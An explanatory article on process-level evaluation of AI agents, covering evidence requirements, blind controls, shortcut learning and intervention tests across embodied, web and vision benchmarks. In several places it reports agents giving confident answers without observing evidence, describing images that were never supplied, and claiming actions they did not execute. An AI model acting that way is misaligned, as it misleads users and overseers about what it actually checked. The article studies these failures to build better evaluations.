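# Process-level evaluation of AI agents: checking whether correct actions rest on evidence

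## What a success score records and what it leaves out

Process-level evaluation means grading how an AI agent reached its result as well as the result itself. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop. It receives an observation (a camera image, a web page, a database reply), writes some reasoning, and chooses an action, which leads to the next observation. The loop runs until the agent gives an answer or stops. Developers now use agents to steer robots in simulated homes, move robot arms, operate web browsers and desktop software, and handle refunds and bookings through a company's own tools.

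The harness is the software around the model. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions and records both. The full record of one run, in order, is the trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The guide also distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, if a flight-booking agent ends with a message that the flight is booked, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

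Most agent benchmarks grade the outcome. Final-action accuracy, or task success, is the share of runs whose last action or answer is correct. It is useful because a script can usually check it, and there is little room to dispute whether, for example, a reservation exists. But it doesn't record how the agent reached the answer. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites, describes an agent that had to find out what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition tied to stress and emotional exhaustion. The page it had reached was a keyword search with hits such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen. A grader who reads only the answer could easily mark it correct.

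### Grounding, evidence requirements and shortcuts

Grounding is the dependence of a claim or action on what the agent observed in this run. (Work on computer-use agents also has "GUI grounding", which means finding the button or field that an instruction refers to. An agent can be excellent at that and still answer from memory.)

An evaluator judging grounding has to decide beforehand which facts the agent must observe for its action or answer to be justified. These facts are called evidence requirements. Nam and colleagues require each one to be observable on the website, necessary to justify an answer, and independent of any particular answer or route. For example, if a user asks about a protection plan, the agent must have seen the plan's name, price, accident cover and warranty terms, but it can find them on any pages.

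Many correct answers need no such evidence. For example, a model can state the boiling point of water without a camera. Requiring evidence makes sense for facts that can change between runs, such as a price, which cupboard holds the mugs, or whether an appliance was left on. A model can only guess at these facts from its training. Sometimes it guesses very well, and then the test has a shortcut, which is a cue or routine that gives correct outcomes without the ability the test is meant to measure.

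### The robot that never looks at the stove

In a constructed example, owners in 100 different homes ask a household robot whether the stove is off. The robot never enters the kitchen and always answers "off". It is right 95 times because stoves are usually off. Its final-action accuracy is therefore 95%, but it fails the evidence requirement in every run because it has never seen the stove's controls.

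The owner learns nothing from the answer, because they could have put the chance of the stove being off at 95% before asking and have no reason to change that estimate afterwards. Owners ask because the stove might be on, and the robot fails in all five homes where it is.

Another robot drives to the kitchen every time but misreads the controls in one home out of 20, equally often whether the stove is on or off, so it also scores 95%. When this robot reports "off", the probability that the stove is off rises from 95% to 99.7% (0.95 × 0.95, divided by 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). When it reports "on", the probability that the stove is on rises from 5% to 50%, which is enough reason to send someone back to check. In a building where half the stoves are on, the robot that looks still scores 95%, while the robot that guesses drops to 50%.

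A success score can count an answer as correct even when the agent never found the evidence for it. In *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), an agent in simulated houses reached none of its 200 targets but answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% with no images. Software agents face the same problem whenever the right answer is that something did not happen. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a test of agents that search company records, asks whether anyone wrote a postmortem (a review after a failure) for a given incident. A correct "no" passes only if the agent also searched the places where the document would be.

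### Why one accuracy fits many agents

Let E stand for the event that the agent obtained the required evidence. Then, for any agent on any set of tasks,

accuracy = P(E) × P(correct given E) + P(not E) × P(correct given not E)

This is the law of total probability, and it separates the two terms that a success score adds together. P(E) is 0 for the guessing robot, so all of its 95% comes from the right-hand term, while P(E) is 1 for the looking robot, so all of its 95% comes from the left-hand term. A third robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to visit the kitchen also scores 95%, because 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.95.

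In general, raising P(E) by one percentage point changes accuracy by P(correct given E) minus P(correct given not E) percentage points. A good shortcut shrinks this difference. On the stove task it is zero, so accuracy is the same at every value of P(E). Even where the difference is not zero, nobody can calculate P(E) from accuracy alone, because the two conditional probabilities are also unknown.

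Nam and colleagues found such a tie among agents built on Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Each agent succeeded on 18 of the 22 English tasks that depend on visual cues. The Claude and GPT agents had each seen the required evidence in 16 of their 18 successes, and the Gemini agent in 12. A difference of four tasks is small, and so is the sample, but task success alone doesn't show any difference between the agents.

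*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports enough data to fill in every term. Its benchmark has 250 tasks in 27 simulated indoor environments. In one task, the agent must count the mugs in a home, which requires searching several rooms and opening a cupboard. One check tests whether the final answer or final state of the scene is correct. A separate evidence check tests whether the agent observed the required objects, searched the required places and performed the required interactions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed the evidence check in 38.0% of runs. It was correct in 50.5% of those runs and in 24.5% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.380 × 0.505 + 0.620 × 0.245, or 34.4%.

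### Four kinds of run

Each run falls into one of four cases, depending on its outcome and evidence. The table gives the counts for four of the seven models that Ran and colleagues tested, calculated from their published percentages.

| Model (250 runs each) | Accuracy | Right, with evidence | Right, without evidence | Wrong, with evidence | Wrong, without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34.4% | 48 | 38 | 47 | 117 |
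| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.0% | 79 | 31 | 54 | 86 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 71 | 39 | 67 | 73 |
| GPT-6-astra | 73.2% | 173 | 10 | 36 | 31 |

A supported success, in which the agent reaches the right outcome with the evidence in hand, is the best reason to expect it to be right again when the facts change. It doesn't guarantee this, because an agent can obtain evidence without using it. A robot could point its camera at the stove and say "off" out of habit. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) argues that a high success rate cannot distinguish an agent that perceives from one that follows a routine. Nam and colleagues catch part of this problem by also checking whether the claims in the final answer follow from what was on the screen. Their Gemini agent succeeded on 83.2% of all tasks: 48.6% with the evidence and only claims it supported, 21.8% with the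 evidence but claims that went beyond it, and 12.7% without ever having seen the evidence it needed.

The guessing robot reaches the right outcome without evidence. Such an agent should be trusted only under the conditions of the test, because a change in how often stoves are on would make its guesses unreliable. Flynt calls a wider version of this problem "state-invalid correct", which also covers answers drawn from records that the person in question had no permission to read, or that did not yet exist at the date in question. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, has a similar rule that a correct final state does not by itself count as supported by the agent's observations.

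The number of runs with a correct outcome but unmet requirements depends heavily on who wrote the requirements. Ran and colleagues counted 206 such runs across the seven models, and 106 of them come from a single type of task, in which the agent must find two landmarks and then say in which direction its starting point lies. The harness supplies the starting and final positions, which are enough to work out the direction, so an agent that skips the landmarks has left part of its instructions undone but has not guessed. The other task types account for the remaining 100, out of 1,540 runs, or 6.5%. That is the better estimate of unsupported answers on this benchmark, and it is much less alarming than the raw counts in the table. Nam and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own criterion, which may give too little credit to answers that combine observation with reasonable common sense.

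When an agent has the evidence but still gets the outcome wrong, more exploration will probably not help, because the fault lies in how the agent perceived, remembered or reasoned about what it had seen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both have 44.0% accuracy, and Kimi met the evidence requirements slightly more often, in 138 runs against 133. But Kimi was right in only 51% of those runs, against 59% for Sonnet, and matched Sonnet's overall accuracy by giving more correct answers without the evidence. On 250 tasks, the gap between 51% and 59% could be due to chance. If it is real, Kimi's developers would gain more from improving how it uses evidence than from improving how it searches.

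The most common case for GPT-5.6-sol is "wrong without evidence", with 117 runs. These runs show little about the agent's judgement, because it never had the evidence it needed to judge. They are also the least misleading failures, because the success score already counts them as failures.

### Three measures of process

An evaluator who learns that evidence was missing still does not know how the agent went wrong. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, a position paper by Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), lists some of the problems that accuracy can hide: skipped steps, made-up tool use, and reliance on outdated knowledge from training. Three measures cover most of these problems.

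Evidence seeking measures the agent's efforts to obtain the required evidence. It detects agents that never look or give up too soon, such as the robot that stays out of the kitchen.

Looking at the order of an agent's observations and actions can reveal that it acted before checking or never checked at all. For example, a robot might announce "off" at the front door and only then go to see. The customer-service agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) pays a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible.

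A check for reasoning-action consistency detects when an agent's account of its findings and actions does not match its trajectory. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) has two error codes for this mismatch, one for actions the agent claimed but did not execute and one for actions it executed but did not claim.

An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. A robot that announces "off" at the door and then drives to the kitchen has sought and obtained the evidence, and only the order of its actions shows that its answer didn't rest on that evidence. *RoboQuest* (2026), which tests agents on physical search and inspection, attributes 9–11% of failures to decisions made before the agent had the necessary evidence.

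### History

A model can answer correctly without using the evidence it was given. Researchers first ran into this problem in visual question answering, where a model receives an image and a question about it. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), the best model scored 19.43% with images and 17.15% without them, while people who answered without images scored 7.86%. *VQA* (2015) found that answering "yes" to everything beat a model that saw the image and ignored the question. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues showed that answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87% on that dataset's questions beginning "Do you see a". They then paired a question with two similar images that have different answers, so that no rule based on the question alone can get both right. The same problem appeared when models had to move around to find answers. In *Blindfold Baselines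 for Embodied QA* (2018), a program looked up the closest question in the training data and gave its most frequent answer. It scored 48.45% on questions about simulated houses, where trained navigating agents scored between 38.74% and 53.58%, depending on the method and on how near the target they started. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) reported nearly 50% from language alone. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) measured navigation accuracy, a process measure, as well as answer accuracy, and found that the question-only program was the best at answering but no better than random at navigating. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models still score 49–60% with the image withheld.

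*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its examples include a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the image, and rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Meanwhile, researchers on mathematical reasoning had begun grading the steps of solutions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reduced the share of solutions with faulty reasoning, among those with correct final answers, from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one grading model on final answers and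 another on human labels for each step, then had each pick the best of many candidate solutions to competition problems. The step-trained grader did clearly better, picking a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The paper also notes that final-answer checks misgrade solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Checking an agent's reasoning is much like checking a mathematical solution, but a reader can check the solution from the text alone, whereas an agent's evidence lies in the images, pages and database replies it received. If the camera never saw the stove, even a faultless written argument that the stove is off does not show that the agent had evidence for it.

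## Checking whether a task can be solved without looking

Before judging the agent, an evaluator should audit the task to learn how often a model can be right without observing anything. The evaluator runs the same questions several times, gives the model a little more information each time, and notes where the score rises.

Garg and colleagues built such a ladder of controls for the agent that answered 45.5% of its questions without reaching a single target. Their test set has 200 episodes in 53 simulated houses. In each episode, the agent must find a target object that is out of sight at the start, then answer multiple-choice questions about what was visible along a reference route that the benchmark's own planner took to the target. There are 800 questions in all. The simulator logs the visible objects in every frame, and a program writes the questions from this log and stores a list of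 supporting frames with each one.

### From chance to a replayed route

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 33.0% |
| Answer options only | 39.0% |
| Question and options, no images | 45.4% |
| Question, options and images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| Question, options and supporting images from a replay of the reference route | 57.4% |

Random choice scores 33.0% because, of the 800 questions, 175 have two options, 245 have three and 380 have four. This rate is the average of one over the number of options, or (175/2 + 245/3 + 380/4) / 800. An evaluator who assumed that every question had four options would put chance at 25% and overstate every other score's margin over chance by eight points.

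The options alone accounted for another six points. Either the correct option looks more plausible than the wrong ones, or the model favours a letter that happens to be correct more often. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) separated these causes using four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. With the questions hidden, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on a set of 8,128 items, which looks better than the 25% expected by chance. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the items, so that habit alone would have given it 28.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had no such habit and scored 51.5%. Wrong options in a law exam often misstate the law, and a model that knows the law can spot them. For example, one item offers "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions", and only the first matches the civil code,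 regardless of the question. To cancel out position habits, an evaluator can put the correct option in each position in turn and average the four scores. A model that ignores what the options say will then average exactly 25%.

The blind control adds the question but still includes no images. In the audit by Garg and colleagues, this raised the score by 6.4 points. A model can answer some questions without seeing anything. For example, it can safely say that no toilet was visible in the kitchen. However, the blind prompt also named the room that held the target, which the prompts with images did not, so the 6.4 points combine the effect of the question with the effect of that hint.

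The agent's own exploration added 0.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero because each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Exploration didn't help because the agent barely moved. According to the navigation log, it travelled 1.03 metres on average, while the reference routes averaged between 6.6 metres (one room) and 22.9 metres (four or more rooms). The harness stopped it as stuck in 172 of the 200 episodes. Every action it issued was valid, so checking the format of its commands would have found no errors.

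In the replay, the harness drove the robot along the reference route and gave the model the supporting frames. The same model then scored 11.9 points more than it had from its own exploration, so the agent had missed helpful evidence that was available. But the replay supplied both a good route and a selection of frames. An agent that followed the whole route would still have to work out which of its images mattered.

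### What the total hides

The scores for the eight question families indicate that the agent's images affected its answers, even though the overall scores were nearly tied at 45.4% and 45.5%.

| Question family | Questions | Options only | Blind | Own exploration | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence across rooms | 131 | 51.9% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| Count over the whole route | 120 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
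| Rooms visited | 116 | 32.8% | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Existence of an object | 113 | 31.0% | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Presence-change | 102 | 49.0% | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Room identification | 80 | 28.7% | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Order of first sighting | 73 | 60.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Counting | 65 | 24.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

With images from its own exploration, the model did 17 points worse than blind on existence and 19 points worse on room identification, but 26 points better on presence-change and 14 points better on order. Losing the room hint may explain part of the drop. The gains and losses cancel, so exploration did not improve the overall score, but the answers clearly changed, so we can't conclude that the images had no influence.

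Garg and colleagues class four families, with 397 of the 800 questions, as largely answerable from text: persistence, existence, room identification and order. The model scored 60.3% on the 73 order questions from the options alone, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The published examples of order and presence-change questions have two options each, and the two families together have 175 questions, exactly the number of two-option questions in the test. If these are the same questions, guessing scores 50% on both families, and the 60.3% could be luck. Room identification is a clearer problem because the model scored 65.0% without images and 65.4% with the right ones, although the room hint may account for much of the score without images.

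The questions about rooms visited have a leak that no blind control can detect. The agent must say how many rooms the robot entered, and in the replay it receives the supporting frames, usually about one per room. The number of frames equals the correct answer in 69 of the 116 questions, so a program that counts the images without opening them would score 59.5%. A better rule, based on the published counts, is to answer "two" for one or two images and "four" for three or four. Chosen with hindsight on these same questions, it would score 69.8%, slightly more than the model scored with the images. The model's rise from 32.8% to 68.1% may therefore not depend on what the images show.

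Presence-change questions have the opposite fault. A typical one asks whether a bed was visible and later gone from view. In the published example, the bed is in view in frames 0 and 1 and out of view from frame 2, so the answer is "yes". But the program that selects supporting frames takes the first and last frames in which the object is visible. The model therefore receives frames 0 and 1, which both show the bed, and has no evidence that it ever left the view. A model that reads these images perfectly has good reason to answer "no", and the test marks it wrong. This is probably why the replay scored only 39.6% here, while the agent that stayed in place scored 61.8%. Even when the answer key is correct, someone has to check that the selected frames support it.

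Without the two faulty families, the replay scores about 59% on the remaining 582 questions, the blind model, which sees no images, 50%, and the exploring agent 45%. The replay's lead over the blind model shrinks from 12 points to about 9, and the exploring agent scores lower than the blind model.

The ladder's results come from Qwen3-VL-4B, an Alibaba model with only 4 billion parameters, so its failure to reach any target doesn't show that larger agents would fail. The harness also made the task harder by showing the model only the current image, with no history, and by stopping it after eight steps without a change of position, even if it was turning to look around. The 57.4% doesn't show how much a stronger model could read from the same 256-by-256-pixel frames. A larger model might also guess better, so 45.4% is best read as a lower bound on how much of the test needs no images. The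 faults in the frame lists don't depend on the model.

### Stronger models without images

Larger models do guess well without the picture. For *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests, and tried to keep only those that need a picture. Five commercial models averaged 72.7% when given the text and the picture as separate inputs. Given only the text, they averaged 51.5%, compared with 25.9% by chance, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0%.

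Memorised exam questions explain little of this. Gemini's responses included a claim to remember the question in 253 cases, but the researchers could match only 56 of those to the original exams, and removing them changed average accuracy by 0.06 points. This check misses any memorisation not stated in the responses. 78% of Gemini's blind responses applied subject knowledge or eliminated implausible options.

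Models may also describe pictures that don't exist. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any image or mentioning that it was missing. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and, in another case, diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. An agent whose screenshot fails to load could easily invent its contents in the same way, and its log would look normal.

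The same work found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six image and video benchmarks when the visual input was removed. Those models are about a year old, but the problem persists with newer ones. In *HumanVQA*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 55.2% without the image.

Careful design can make a test hard to pass by blind guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. It requires free-form answers and includes only 522 of the 3,466 questions drafted. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them, and it passed only four tasks blind on all three attempts. The blind passes cluster on questions with two possible answers, where the model picked one and invented supporting details. Question format matters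 in other tests too. In *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, an 8-billion-parameter text model scored 46.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that are mostly multiple choice, and 1.0% on ChartQA, which asks for values from charts.

Comparing blind scores across tests requires a correction for chance. On a four-option test where a model scores 68% with images, random guessing already "keeps" 37% of that accuracy. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance rate from both scores before dividing:

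blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

For a small model on two visual benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, the uncorrected ratios were 0.83 and 0.85. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the benchmarks differed much more in how well the model could do without the images than the uncorrected ratios had suggested. The table applies the formula to other published scores. For MMMU-Pro, it uses the blind results of Asadi and colleagues. MMMU-Pro is a version of MMMU whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

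| Test | Model | Chance | Blind | With images | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, replay | Qwen3-VL-4B | 33.0% | 45.4% | 57.4% | 0.51 |
| *VMMU* | Average of five | 25.9% | 51.5% | 72.7% | 0.55 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 25.0% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.45 |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | GPT-6-astra | 0% | 6.6% | 53.6% | 0.12 |

### Why a blind score doesn't settle how the agent answered

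A high blind score shows that a question can be answered without the image, but not that a model given the image ignored it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score in *HumanVQA* rises from 55.2% to 93.5% when the model gets the image, so it must be using the image on many questions, and it may well be using it on the guessable ones too. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images.

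There is some reason for suspicion, because training gives a model little incentive to look when answers are predictable. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how little. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. In standard training, the best model that uses the image beats the best model that ignores it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

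where H measures remaining uncertainty. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If 95% of stoves are off and the image always settles the matter, it is 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if half of them are on. On the ten kinds of visual question in their study, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points.

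Comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image doesn't settle whether it used the image either. Dang and colleagues found that 42% of the models' errors with the image repeated the answer they had given without it, and read this as a sign that the models stuck to their first guess. Some of that overlap must be coincidence, since two random picks from four options agree a quarter of the time and a plausible wrong option is more likely to be picked both times. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Mirage Probes*, which looks inside models for signs of invented images. They labelled a response as suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, but they call this label only a proxy because nobody can tell from the output alone whether the model invented an image.

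Low blind scores can also mislead, because the blind prompt itself sometimes lowers the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower in most question categories when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Many evaluators use the first kind of prompt, so they probably underestimate how many questions can be answered without the image. Counting refusals as wrong answers has the same effect.

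A model that fails a test without looking may also learn to pass it that way after training on similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, compared VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video whose questions come from templates, with MMStar, a test whose designers had selected questions that need the image. An untrained text-only model scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions of both, close to chance. The researchers then split each test into five parts, trained the model on the text and answers of four, and scored it on the fifth, rotating until they had covered every question. The score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. VSI-Bench had patterns the model could learn from text alone. For example, more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". This matters when developers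 train an agent in the same simulator that generates its test. When the researchers trained a video model on 10,000 questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it.

Some other shortcuts are available only when the images are supplied. In the audit by Garg and colleagues, the rooms-visited questions have the lowest blind score of any family, 28.4%, but a model can answer most of them by counting the images. An evaluator can check for this shortcut by using a fixed number of images for every question, or by replacing the images with the same number of blanks.

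Even on a test with no shortcuts, a low blind score describes the questions, so it can't be used to tell whether an agent looked in a particular run. An agent that never looked will still get some answers right by luck. Finding those runs requires checking what the agent observed, as ROAM-Bench does.

### What to do with a leaky item

Removing every question that a model answers correctly without the image also removes sound questions, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues removed each question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. If three models guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so this method would remove most of even a perfectly sound test. The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong without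 the image, which artificially lowers their scores. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the filtering, which is below chance. The researchers warn against treating such scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that weren't used to filter the questions.

Ovcharov tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on each item eight times with the options shuffled, and rejected an item only after five or more correct blind answers. Random guessing reaches that threshold 2.7% of the time, so the rule avoided most rejections due to luck. Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining items, suggesting that the filter had worked. But on these same 8,128 items, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% without seeing a question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Filtering against one model doesn't prevent a stronger one from answering blind, so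 an evaluator has to repeat the blind control whenever a new model is released.

It also helps to compare any filter with random removal of the same number of questions. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules about its answer patterns. For their trained video model, the gap between scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4, so the widening came from which questions the filter removed. The filter also changed what the test covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. They therefore released the filtered version as a separate test rather than a replacement.

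Rewriting is better when the cause is known and lies in how the question was built. The presence-change questions need one more frame, showing the view after the object has gone. The rooms-visited questions need a fixed number of images. If the options give the answer away, the evaluator can ask for a free-form answer, or list the candidate statements in the question and offer options such as "i and iii". Ovcharov found no leak in LEXam, a law benchmark which uses such options. Writing new wrong options is riskier. When Ovcharov tried it, blind accuracy fell to 16.8%, well below chance, and a model can exploit that too by avoiding the option that looks most plausible.

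For the remaining leaky items, reporting them separately is usually the best choice. This keeps all the data, including realistic tasks, since many real questions have a likely answer. Dang and colleagues published scores for the full set and for the 2,051 questions left after removing those that all five models had answered blind. Average accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.8% and the ranking of the models stayed the same, so readers can see how much the leak affected that comparison. For an agent, the report should give chance, blind accuracy and accuracy with observations for each type of task, because in a single total, a 26-point gain on one type can offset a 19-point loss on another.

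## Testing which inputs an agent acts on

A blind control shows what a model can answer without an input, but not whether an agent uses that input when it is available. An intervention test checks this. The evaluator changes one input so that a different action becomes correct, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the agent's action changes as it should. With the household robot, the evaluator would turn on a stove. The robot will change its answer to "on" if it reads the controls, but not if it always answers "off".

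### Designing the change

To test whether an agent acts on an input, an edit to that input has to change which action is correct. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions where software agents would come across them. On AppWorld, a set of tasks done through apps, agents saw the offer of a solution in over 90% of attempts and used it in under 7%. Engländer reads this as a lack of curiosity, which may be right. But agents could still solve the task in the ordinary way, so ignoring the offer wasn't a mistake, and the result can't show that they failed to take in what they saw.

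Every agent should also face the same situations. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small agents that repeat failed tool calls, freezes single decision points and shows them to every model. The researchers wrote the failed call instead of waiting for each model to make its own mistake. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so comparing models on their own mistakes would confound model size with test difficulty.

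Chen and Chen measure the agent's reaction to an edit with a quantity they call responsiveness:

R = σ × [P(A | edited input) − P(A | original input)]

Here A is the action that the edit makes right or wrong, and P is the probability that the agent chooses it. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if less likely. The score is 1 for an agent that follows the edit perfectly and 0 for one that ignores it.

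For example, an agent looking for a mug arrives at a shelf that holds only a book. The evaluator adds a mug to the shelf, so A is "take the mug" and σ is +1. Chen and Chen sample eight responses to each prompt. If the agent tries to take the mug in none of the eight original responses and six of the eight edited ones, R is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. In the reverse test, the evaluator removes a mug, so σ is −1. If the agent tries to take the mug in all eight original responses and two of the eight edited ones, R is −1 × (0.25 − 1) = 0.75. An agent that tries to take a mug in six of eight responses whether or not there is one scores 0, even though it is usually right when the mug is there.

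### Household games that a fixed routine can solve

Chen and Chen's test, LOOKOUT, uses ALFWorld, a set of text-based games with household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent receives the task, its last two steps, a description of what is in front of it, and a list of allowed actions.

To find out how much of this a player needs, the researchers wrote a script that visits cabinets, drawers and tables in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object usually was in the training games. At each stop, the script checks only whether the target is there. Once it has the target, it runs a standard sequence for that type of task. It solved all 134 "unseen" games, which take place in rooms outside the training set, in 9.7 steps on average. ALFWorld's built-in expert program, which has access to hidden facts about the game, solved 90.3%.

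The script can also find the target without reading the descriptions. The game permits "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is in cabinet 4, so the list of permitted actions reveals where the target is. A version of the script that reads only this list also solved all 134 games. Its success rate fell to 18.7% when the researchers used a decoy list that includes taking the target as an option at every stop. The version that reads the descriptions still solved every game.

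The researchers then ran six open models through the same changes. The strongest was GiGPO-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B trained on ALFWorld with a reinforcement learning method called GiGPO. ALFWorld has no images, so emptying the descriptions is equivalent to blindfolding the agent. The table shows the share of unseen games that three of the trained agents solved.

| Agent | Normal | Descriptions emptied | Decoy list | Both | Actions sometimes fail | False hint |
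|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% | 64.9% |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

Emptying the descriptions lowered GiGPO-7B's score by 17.2 points, and the decoy list lowered it by 8.2. If these losses added up, the agent would score 66.4% with both changes. It scored 23.9%, because it could no longer use one input when the other was spoiled. An evaluator who only emptied the descriptions would wrongly conclude that this agent hardly uses them. Whenever two inputs carry the same information, the evaluator has to spoil them together as well as separately.

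The responsiveness scores show which input influences an agent more. GiGPO-7B scored 0.50 when the researchers edited only the description and 0.25 when they edited only the list. The smaller GiGPO-1.5B had the opposite pattern, with 0.24 and 0.44. Editing only one input complicates these scores because it makes the two inputs contradict each other. An agent that sees a mug but finds no permitted action for taking it has some reason not to try. When the researchers edited both inputs so that they agreed, GiGPO-7B scored 0.69.

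That 0.69 is an average over four kinds of edit: adding a target, removing one, showing a closed container as open and empty, and reporting that a successful action had failed. GiGPO-7B scored 0.03 on the last kind, so it must have averaged about 0.9 on the other three. It responds very well to changes in its surroundings but almost never to reports that its own action failed.

The same weakness appeared in full games. The researchers made 30% of manipulations fail and the game display "Nothing happens," to which the correct response is to repeat the action. The script, which never checks its results, fell from a 100% success rate to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any action that produced this message restored the rate to 100%. GiGPO-7B repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, but its success rate fell only to 87.3% because it detected the failure later, when the game didn't permit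 its next action. This delay added 7.4 steps per game.

When given a false hint about the target's location, GiGPO-7B went to the named place first in every unseen game. Checking there first is reasonable, but it lost 26.9 points, which suggests it often failed to recover when the target wasn't there.

When the researchers removed the action list, no agent solved any games, partly because the list also supplies the exact names of things. For instance, GiGPO-7B wrote "coffee table 1" for an object that the game calls "coffeetable 1". The test therefore showed nothing about perception. Removing an input can break an agent for reasons unrelated to the evidence in it, so changing the input's content is usually more informative.

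### Robot arms that reach for the old position

The same method works with camera images. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs the movements of a robot arm. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. It recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the task succeeded, which separates choosing the right place from the rest of the task.

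In one test, the requested object and another object on the table switched places, while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's training position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, went to the training position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42.

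The swap test alone can't show what sent the arm there, because two different shortcuts lead to the same spot. If the task is to pick up the soup, the word "soup" may send the arm to where the soup always stood in training. The rest of the table, which looks as it did in the soup demonstrations, may also be enough to trigger that movement, whatever the instruction says. Zhang and colleagues call the first the instruction shortcut and the second the scene shortcut.

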